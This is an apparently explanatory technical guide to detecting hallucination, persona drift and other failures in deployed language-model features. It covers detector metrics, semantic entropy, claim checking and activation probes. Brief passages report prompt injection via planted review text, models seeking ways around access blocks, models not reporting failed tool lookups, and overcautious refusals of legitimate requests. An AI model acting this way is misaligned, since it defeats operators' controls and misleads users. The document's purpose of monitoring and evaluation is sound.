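# Detecting hallucination, persona drift and other anomalous behaviour in deployed language-model features

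## Deployed language-model features and how they misbehave

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies build these models into features, such as a support chat on a shop's website, a button that summarises the news, or an assistant that writes code. A feature is the whole product function, made up of the model, its instructions, data sources and settings, and the tools it can operate. A deployment is one running instance of a feature, for a given country, customer or group of servers. The operator is the organisation that runs the feature, often using a model made by another company.

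Unlike most software, a language-model feature can fail without showing an error or alerting an engineer. A support chat may tell a customer, politely and in good English, that she has sixty days to return a pair of shoes when the shop allows thirty. That reply has the same form as a correct one, so finding such failures requires different methods from those used for visible errors.

### One request through a support chat

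Suppose the customer types, "I bought these in the sale five weeks ago, can I still send them back?" Several pieces of software handle her message before she reads a reply, and each can go wrong.

A user's message can itself contain a false premise. If a customer wrongly writes "since sale items have a sixty-day return period", the model should correct her before answering, but models often fail to do so. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight question-answering systems on the EU's data protection law and on a national civil code in French. They found that the systems were particularly likely to make unsupported claims when a question rested on a false premise.

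A router then passes the request to one of many servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure at this step. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August it affected 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, some users were affected much more than others.

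The server places the operator's standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of the customer's message. The prompt might give the chat a name, restrict it to orders and deliveries, and forbid it to promise refunds. A mistake in the prompt affects every conversation at once, and the operator cannot count on the model to resist it. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that calls for statements it recognizes as false, when it assesses the harm as low.

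Next, a search component fetches passages from the shop's help pages and adds them to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search may return last year's returns policy, or nothing useful. How the search affects the answers depends on the model that writes them. Das and colleagues found that, for answers on data protection law, switching from a search that matched keywords to one that matched meaning raised the share of GPT-5's answers with at least one unsupported claim from 20.1% to 36.2%, but lowered GPT-4's share from 30.9% to 20.1%. An operator who tests the search and the model separately could miss a fault that appears only when they are used together.

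Retrieved text can also contain instructions planted by an outsider, a technique called prompt injection. A product review might include an instruction for the chat to ask customers for their card details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,810 such attacks. With fifteen attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

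The model turns all this input into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Operators usually remove the least likely tokens before the draw to avoid nonsense. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Anthropic found that on some of its chips one part of this calculation ran at 16-bit precision and another at 32-bit. The two parts could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the draw. A separate fault at the same step put stray Thai characters into English replies. Anthropic traced both faults to the infrastructure around the model.

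To look up the order date, the model writes a command that other software carries out, and the result comes back as more text. If the lookup fails, the model should tell the shop's customer. Otherwise, the customer would get a confident answer about an order that no software had looked up. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that would normally need a search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting the final messages that don't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times that of GPT-6 Astra.

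The reply goes to the customer and into the conversation history, which the model receives again with the customer's next message, so an early mistake becomes part of what the model bases later answers on. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HalluHard*, a test that uses three-turn conversations, and found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later.

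### What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly is a departure from the feature's specification or from its past behaviour. The specification is what the operator has said the feature should do, including the documents it should follow. Testing against past behaviour is easier to automate because it requires only a record of earlier replies, while testing against the specification requires a standard for judging each reply.

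Comparing a feature's replies with its past behaviour can miss errors and can also flag acceptable replies. Suppose a shop cut its return period from sixty days to thirty in March, but its chat feature still gives the period as sixty. Those replies are wrong even though the feature's behaviour has not changed. In April the operator installs a new model whose replies are half as long. A comparison with March would raise an alarm, although the replies are accurate and the specification has no rule on length.

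Real updates are often harder to classify. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is about the same. This change in behaviour may be harmless in a quiz game, but it would be a defect in a medicines helpline whose specification requires it to say "I don't know" when in doubt.

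### Kinds of failure

The most common complaint is hallucination, in which the model presents as fact something that is false or that its source does not support. *SHAM-Bench*, a collection of human-annotated examples (Huang and Lane, 2026), includes both errors in its definition, but one can occur without the other. A chat that promises sixty days when the help page gives thirty has departed from its source, as Apple's false news summaries did. A chat that faithfully repeats an outdated help page gives false information that its source supports. Checking answers against the documents will catch only the first chat's error.

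Unsupported claims also differ in severity, since some go beyond the source and others contradict it. Das and colleagues report that when GPT-5 with meaning-based search answered questions on data protection law, 36.2% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim and 5.3% contained a claim that contradicted the source. In the same table, however, several systems, mostly on the civil code, have a higher share of answers with a contradicted claim than with any unsupported claim. This cannot happen if both shares are based on the same labels, so the split should carry limited weight.

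Citations do not guarantee that a model's claims are supported. Fan and colleagues found that, on research questions, web search cut the rate of bad references from GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the rate at which the cited work failed to support what the model attributed to it fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its intended character during a single conversation. For example, a shop's brisk assistant might start to write like an intimate friend after forty messages with a lonely customer. A persona shift is a change in character across all conversations after an update to the model or its instructions, as when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Single-question tests can reveal a shift, but drift appears only in longer conversations.

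A damaged reply may switch into another script, repeat one line over and over, or ask for information the customer has already given, such as an order number from two messages earlier. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, puts repetitive loops and self-completed replies in a separate error category. It records five cases for OpenAI's o3 in October 2025 and none for GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

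A chat feature breaches its instructions when it does something its operator has forbidden, such as granting a refund that only staff may approve. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office work, starting just after an access error or a policy warning had blocked them. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the block in 19% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. Most of these tests were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the controls used in production.

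Language-model features can also refuse legitimate requests. For example, a chat feature might decline to tell a customer how to dispose of a leaking battery because the question mentions acid. Attempts to reduce harmful answers can make needless refusals more common. On coding requests related to computer security, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. An operator who counted only harmful answers would have missed the increase in needless refusals.

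### How often current models hallucinate

In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, and software engineering. Models gain points for correct answers and lose points for wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. A net score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

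Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Its published scores imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly.

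A model's "hallucination rate" depends on the denominator used. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all answers that were not correct, which in effect measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the correct one. By that definition, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% and Fable 5.1's is roughly 69%. With a different denominator, the same Fable 5.1 run gives a rate of 22%.

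Neither number is a forecast for the shop's support chat, which has help pages to draw on and faces easier questions. Results on other tasks scatter widely:

- In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, five models tested in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 among them, produced no hallucinations at all. The subject was narrow.
- *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for code and checked the software packages they named. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the mentions referred to packages that do not exist.
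- The legal systems of Das and colleagues put an unsupported claim in anything from 8.3% to 48.3% of answers. The models behind them, from Llama 3 to GPT-5, are no longer current.
- Fan and colleagues chose hard questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and demanded citations where the subject allowed them. Their best result, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still averaged 30.2%, against 60.0% without search. These models date from late 2025.

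The unit of counting can reverse a ranking of models. In the package test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named but the lowest per response, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts and refusals contain no package names. The choice of test conversations matters as much. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns that the resulting rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. Operators who want to know the rate for a particular feature have to measure it on that feature's own traffic.

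### Why ordinary monitoring misses these failures

Operators of web services have long monitored uptime (the share of time a service is available), latency (how long a response takes) and the number of requests that end in an error. These measures all describe how the service delivers responses. A server attaches a status code to each response, typically 200 for success and a number in the 500s for a fault on the server's side. The promise of sixty days arrives in a fraction of a second with code 200, so the monitoring software records it as a success.

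Some failures show up in metrics or logs. A reply stuck in a loop runs long, which raises latency and cost, and a failed order lookup may appear in the order system's error log. But if the model writes a fluent answer after the failed lookup, the customer's request still counts as a success.

Better tests of quality can also miss the problem. Anthropic ran benchmarks and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups before general release. Its evaluations did not detect the degradation of August 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' early complaints looked much like the usual variation in feedback. The routing error began on 5 August, and the company deployed its fix on 4 September.

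### Scoring a detector

That leaves examining the content of the replies. A detector is any automatic check that scores a reply or a conversation for a given failure, with a higher score meaning more suspicion. It might be a search for foreign characters or a second language model that grades the first. Any detector makes two kinds of mistake, which three standard metrics describe.

Suppose people carefully label 1,000 replies from the support chat and find 50 hallucinations and 950 sound replies. A detector then scores all 1,000. The counts below are invented.

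| Detector's score | Hallucinations | Sound replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 30 | 19 |
| Middle | 10 | 76 |
| Low | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The operator has to choose a threshold. If the detector flags every reply with a middle or high score, it catches 40 of the 50 hallucinations, so its recall, the share of real failures that it flags, is 80%. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound replies, so its false positive rate is 10%. If it flags only the high scores, recall drops to 60% and the false positive rate to 2%. The operator needs both figures to judge a detector, since one that flagged every reply would have perfect recall.

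AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises the detector across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound reply, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(failure scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

In the table, 60% of hallucinations score high, above 98% of sound replies. Another 20% score in the middle, above the 90% of sound replies that score low. The hallucination therefore scores higher than the sound reply in 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.768 of all pairs. Ties make up another 0.208 of pairs and count half, which gives an AUROC of about 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

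AUROC does not account for how rare a failure is, although rarity affects how many of the flags a reviewer sees are real. At the lower threshold, this detector raises 135 flags per 1,000 replies, of which 40 are real hallucinations. If hallucinations occurred in one reply in 200 instead of one in 20, the same detector, with the same AUROC, would catch four per 1,000 replies and raise about 100 false alarms.

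## Detecting hallucination by checking the text

An operator that rents its model from another company often sees only the input and output text. Some detectors need only this text. They compare a reply with the documents it should follow, with other answers from the same model, or with evidence from a search.

### Comparing each claim with the source

Suppose the shop's help page says that customers have thirty days to return sale items and must pay the postage. The support chat replies, "You have thirty days to send the shoes back, and we'll cover the postage." A claim checker takes the customer's question, the reply and the help page, and works in four steps:

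1. Split the reply into claims that can each be true or false. Here there are two, one about the thirty days and one about the postage.
2. Pair each claim with the source, cutting a long source into passages.
3. Score how well the source supports each claim.
4. Combine the scores, for example by giving the whole reply the score of its worst-supported claim.

The first claim passes and the second fails. Some detectors score whole sentences instead of individual claims, so they would flag the correct figure of thirty days along with the wrong promise about postage.

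A trained classifier can do the scoring. Huang and Lane describe two that work on whole sentences, MiniCheck and AlignScore. MiniCheck was trained partly on real documents from which sentences had been deleted, so that some claims lost their support. AlignScore compares every sentence of the reply with every passage of the source, so five sentences and twenty passages need a hundred comparisons, but the classifier is small enough to make this practical.

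The alternative is a judge model, a language model that receives the question, source and reply and is told to list whatever the source does not support. It needs no special training, but each check requires a call to a language model. Judges also make mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on 200 short answers, comparing its verdicts, which it based on reference answers, with labels from three people for each answer. The judge flagged 95.7% of the real errors (its recall), but only 73.6% of its flags were correct (its precision). The researchers had picked many answers on which the judge disagreed with a simpler score, so its precision on ordinary answers may well be higher. An operator with some human labels of its own can correct for such errors.

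Claim checking depends on the source. It passes a reply that repeats an outdated help page, and it can flag a correct reply if the feature's search step fetched the wrong page. The source's format also matters. Huang and Lane found that AlignScore's precision averaged only 0.25 when the source was a structured record in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. They suggest that AlignScore's training included no such records. A shop's order system may well return data in this format.

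### Asking the model again

Resampling methods need no source. A model generates its replies with some randomness, so when it has no firm basis for an answer, asking again often produces a different one. Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced one such method, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. It asks the model the customer's question several more times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the reply the customer received. In the version most used in later tests, a classifier trained to recognise contradiction compares that reply with each new answer.

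In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues instead measured how much the answers varied in meaning. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. The method has four steps.

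First, ask the model the same question several times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.

The second step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Thirty days" and "You can return them within thirty days" count as the same answer here. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to test whether one answer implied another, after finding that its results agreed well with the judgements of human raters.

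The third step is to estimate the probability p(c) of each group c. The full method adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, adjusted for answer length, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If the model's provider does not reveal those probabilities, a simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the simpler version performed about as well as the full method.

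Fourth, compute the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose the support chat has no help page to consult, and ten attempts at the question about sale shoes give these invented results, using natural logarithms:

| Meaning of the answer | Answers | p(c) | −p(c) log p(c) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thirty days | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| Sixty days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
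| No returns on sale items | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

With ten answers, H ranges from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to log 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ in meaning. The operator flags the question if H exceeds a threshold chosen using labelled examples.

The entropy of 1.03 is a score for the question, so it is the same whether the reply the customer received said thirty days or sixty. SelfCheckGPT scores the reply itself. A reply of "sixty days" would score 0.7, because seven of the ten new answers contradict it, and "thirty days" would score 0.5. Neither method shows which answer is correct.

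The result depends heavily on how the program groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. A chat that sometimes adds "with a receipt" to a correct answer could cause the same false alarm.

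Longer replies take more work to check, because two accurate paragraphs on the same subject may cover different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A reply with eight claims and two questions per claim would need 48 extra answers, plus the comparisons between them.

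Resampling takes considerable compute, even for short replies. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran SelfCheckGPT with ten extra generations per prompt. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer generations on average for the same performance. An operator could also limit resampling to a random sample of its traffic, or to questions where an error would have serious consequences.

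### Errors the model repeats

Suppose that all ten answers say sixty days, but the true period is thirty. The answers form one group with p(c) = 1, so the entropy is 0, because log 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also give 0, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover errors that a model makes consistently, such as those it learned from faulty training data. Another source of such errors in a support chat is an outdated help page that goes into the input every time.

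*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether semantic entropy could distinguish correct answers from wrong answers that a model had repeated, in meaning, across fifteen further samples. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, against 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. The way the errors were selected almost guarantees the low scores, because a correct answer can hardly show less disagreement than a wrong answer that every sample repeats.

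More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. The comparison covered nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If the pattern holds for newer models, resampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues used a second model through a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An operator without access to activations could ask another company's model the same question and compare the answers, although two models that read the same outdated help page may well make the same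 mistake.

### How resampling fared in later tests

In the original paper, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, about 0.1 higher than each competing method. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages supplied with some questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. Most support chats do supply passages, so the result may not apply to those chats.

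Later studies also labelled wrong answers differently. Many earlier ones had used ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer and can mark a long but correct answer as wrong. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE labels with a judge model's, one detector's AUROC on one set of questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy was steadier, averaging 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 for Mistral 7B with the judge's labels.

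Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) obtained lower scores in *OpenHalDet*. They ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five extra answers per question and labels from GPT-4o-mini. On question answering, AUROC across four models ranged from 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy and from 0.63 to 0.74 for the contradiction-based version of SelfCheckGPT. The smaller number of samples may explain part of the gap from the original result. The questions also differed, and included multiple-choice tests and reading comprehension.

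Perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens of a reply were according to the model that wrote it, beat both methods on question answering for all four models. It takes much less computation and needs only one answer, but the operator must have access to the token probabilities. On mathematics, SelfCheckGPT did better than perplexity with three of the four models.

The evidence on resampling conflicts for replies based on retrieved documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested SelfCheckGPT and 21 other methods, most of them based on internal activations, on RAGTruth, a collection of such replies with human labels. Every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, close to guessing. Li and colleagues measured 0.61 to 0.71 for SelfCheckGPT on material from the same collection, but they generated new replies and used a judge model's labels. Until someone explains the difference, an operator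 with good source documents has more reason to check claims against them than to resample.

### Searching for outside evidence

Some claims have no document to check them against, such as a claim that a shoe is waterproof when the shop's own pages don't mention it. A search-based checker splits the reply into claims as before, writes a query for each one, fetches passages from the web or a reference collection, and tests whether they support the claim. It should label each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, so that a claim isn't treated as false just because the search found nothing.

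For open questions and biographies, which had no sources in the original data, Huang and Lane used passages that GPT-5 had retrieved. Every detector received the same passages, so the results show how well the detectors use evidence, but not how often the search fails.

The search may fail by returning pages about last year's model of the shoe, or five pages that all copied the same mistake. A page on the right subject may still not support the claim, as with many of the citations that Fan and colleagues examined. The web also has little information about facts that only the operator knows, such as whether a parcel has left the warehouse. Checking each claim takes at least one search and one comparison, which adds delay. The queries can also pass details of a private conversation to an outside search company.

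### What SHAM-Bench found about training data

Operators can use SHAM-Bench to see how detectors that read a source behave on different kinds of text. It has 6,461 test examples from six datasets, covering open questions, questions about a supplied passage, descriptions of structured data, biographies, summaries and translations. Human annotators marked the exact words that were false or unsupported. Huang and Lane ran seven detectors on the examples but did not test any resampling methods.

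Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that raises 49 flags, 30 of them real, and misses another 20 failures has a precision of 61%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of about 0.61. SHAM-Bench applies the formula to words as well as to whole sentences. The word-level scores of four detectors show how much depends on the test set:

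| Detector | Average over six tasks | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Zhou summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RAGTruth model | 0.518 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| PsiloQA model | 0.239 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

The first two detectors were trained on RAGTruth's human labels, and the third on PsiloQA, a set of artificially generated questions and answers. GPT-5-mini was given instructions but no task-specific training.

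The RAGTruth model has the best average, but two of the six tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth examples, which favours it. GPT-5-mini scored more evenly across tasks, and it had the best average, 0.691, when Huang and Lane scored whole sentences. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5-mini's word-level average from 0.425 to 0.498, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.298 to 0.442.

Huang and Lane attribute the uneven results of the trained detectors to how common hallucinations were in their training data. Unsupported words were rare in the summaries used to train the RAGTruth model, and it marked few words in any text it was given. Its recall was only 0.42 on the Zhou summaries, which came mostly from older systems and in which annotators had marked almost half of the words. The PsiloQA model was trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, and it marked many words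 even where errors were rare. Its recall on the Zhou summaries was 0.89, but its precision on RAGTruth questions was 0.05.

A simplified calculation shows why this happens. A classifier learns both what errors look like and how often they occur in its training data. Suppose a reply has traits that are four times as common in sound replies as in hallucinated ones. If 96% of the training replies contained hallucinations, the odds of a hallucination start at 24 to 1, and the traits reduce them to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. In a deployed feature where 5% of replies contain hallucinations, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same traits reduce them to 1 to 76, a probability of about 1.3%.

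Training data does not fully explain the tendency to miss errors. LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth, but Huang and Lane report that it marked too much text in the Zhou summaries, where its recall was 0.75. The tendency is clear for one detector trained on RAGTruth, but an operator should not assume that every other detector trained on it shares the problem.

The scores depend on the annotators' labels, some of which may be wrong. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the passages that annotators had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the passages that GPT-5-mini missed, and it attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes, though no expert checked that classification. Most of the remaining misses were subtle errors, such as a reply that turned a single example into a general rule or treated a blank entry in a restaurant's record as proof that the restaurant lacked an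 amenity. A support chat would make the second kind of mistake if it read an empty "waterproof" field as "not waterproof".

### Detectors on small on-device models

Some features run a small model directly on a phone or laptop. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two such models, each with about 3 billion parameters and compressed to take up less memory. Each model answered 200 trivia questions without reference material, and the detectors that needed extra answers got five. One detector used the model's own token probabilities, and another simply measured how much wording the reply shared with the extra answers. These are the AUROC values, with 95% confidence intervals:

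| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared wording | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy came last for Llama and first for Qwen, and five of the six pairs of detectors changed order between the models. But the intervals overlap heavily, because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only five. AUROC compares every wrong answer with every correct one, so each of Qwen's five correct answers determined a fifth of the result. The audit shows that a published ranking may not hold for every model, but it cannot establish which detector is best for either Llama or Qwen.

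Mittal and Mittal also tested the four detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, but the automatic labels appear to have failed. A program labelled each answer by comparing its words with a list of right and wrong options. It rated about 60% as correct, although published results for models of this size are below 30%. All four detectors had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.59.

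Mislabelling on that scale would lower the measured score of even a perfect detector. Suppose 50 of 200 answers are truly correct, and the program also accepts half of the 150 wrong ones. It then labels 125 answers correct, but 75 of them (60%) are wrong. A perfect detector would always rank the 75 answers labelled wrong above the 50 truly correct ones, but it could do no better than chance at ranking them above the 75 wrong answers labelled correct. Its measured AUROC would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

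Comparing a model's apparent accuracy with published results is a quick way to catch such a fault. Mittal and Mittal don't report this comparison for their trivia questions, though accuracies of 6.0% and 2.5% are low enough to justify making it.

### What to re-test before adopting a detector

A detector's published score may reflect a flaw in the test set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of the six collections they examined put the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98. Length can be a similar shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple measures of answer length often matched or beat more elaborate detectors. An operator should therefore compare any detector it is considering with a few trivial baselines, such as the length of the reply, and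 adopt the detector only if it does better.

The test replies should come from the feature itself, with its current model, instructions and sampling settings. People should label them against the feature's specification, and two people should label some of the same replies to show how often they disagree. The shop's test set should include replies based on order records as well as help pages, and replies in every language the chat supports.

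The operator should then choose the threshold using a sample of replies in which hallucinations are as common as in the feature's normal use, because a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies would overstate the detector's precision.

Repeated errors need their own test. The operator can put an outdated returns policy into a test copy of the feature and see which detectors flag the resulting error. Catching it will probably require a checker with separate access to the current policy.

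The results apply to the model version the operator tested. A new version can make different errors, and a different detector can rank them best. The labelled questions are worth keeping so that, after an update, the operator can put them to the new model, label its replies, and repeat the comparison before relying on the old threshold.

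## Detecting hallucination from the model's internal activity

An operator that runs a model on its own servers can examine both the text and the many intermediate values the model computes while writing it. These values can differ between true and false statements. A detector that uses them doesn't require a source document or repeated answers, but it needs training first.

### How a linear probe works

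A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer revises. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, has 80 layers, with 8,192 activations per token at each one. A single activation rarely means anything, but patterns across many of them can track properties of the text or the model's character. A measure called the Assistant Axis uses such patterns to follow persona drift.

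A linear probe is a small classifier that turns one such list into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model in the support chat has just written "sixty", and the layer has three activations instead of thousands. With h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 1.2) and b = −1.5, the total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. The sigmoid of 0.9 is about 0.71, so the probe gives a 71% probability that "sixty" is part of a hallucination.

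Training finds w and b from tokens with known labels, where y = 1 means hallucinated and y = 0 means sound. The training program computes p for a token, then changes each weight by a small amount proportional to (y − p) times the matching activation. If "sixty" was wrong, y − p is 0.29, so weights rise where the activations were positive and fall where they were negative, and similar tokens will score higher next time. The program repeats this over thousands of replies and leaves the language model unchanged.

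Obtaining the labels takes the most effort. They can come from people, from reference answers or from another model. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to label each answer by comparing it with a source passage and reference answers. The probe needed those labels only during training.

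Once trained, a probe can score each word as the model generates it. The model has to compute h for "sixty" anyway to choose the next token, so the score is ready before the word "days" appears. The probe adds little delay: even the more elaborate ones that Salehmohamed and colleagues built took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, out of the roughly 4.3 seconds needed to generate and score it.

### Finding invented names, dates and citations

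Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of this idea on long replies in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had some reason to expect a signal, because earlier research had found activation patterns that track whether a model knows a given person or place. They trained probes to find false entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a checker often can't judge a whole claim until the sentence ends.

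Obeso and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 prompts on subjects including medicine, history, famous people and court cases. They asked for as many specific details as possible, so the models' replies contained many entities and many errors. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each reply, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They counted the last two as hallucinated. They discarded any entity that did not match the reply word for word, because Claude occasionally marked text that was not there.

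These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

Obeso and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and repeated the main tests on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. They placed each probe about 95% of the way through the layers, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

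Training had to allow for entities in which only one token is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final digits, so teaching the probe that "born" is also false would confuse it. The researchers combined two measures of error:

loss = (1 − ω) × (token loss) + ω × (entity loss)

The token loss compares every token's score with its label, and tokens inside entities count ten times as much as others. The entity loss uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. The weight on the entity loss, ω, rises from 0 to 1 during training. Training therefore starts by fitting the probe to every token's label and ends by requiring only one high score in each false entity and low scores on all the tokens in a true one.

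They also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable components to a model's layers. These components adjust the activations to make errors easier to detect. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Detector | Long factual replies | Long medical replies | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
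| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no medical conversations from that test and no mathematics problems, so the probes had learned something that carried over to new material.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.71 probably overstates the probe's advantage over semantic entropy. To adapt semantic entropy to long replies, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. After "She was born in", one continuation might give a town and another a year, which would raise the entropy even if both were true. The original method avoids this by using a specific question for each claim. However, perplexity doesn't have this problem, and it did no better than semantic entropy.

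A probe needs long replies in its training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on long replies came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes when tested on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below specialised probes on long replies, however many examples they had. This raises costs for operators, because long replies are much more expensive to label than short answers.

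### What an AUROC of 0.9 allows in practice

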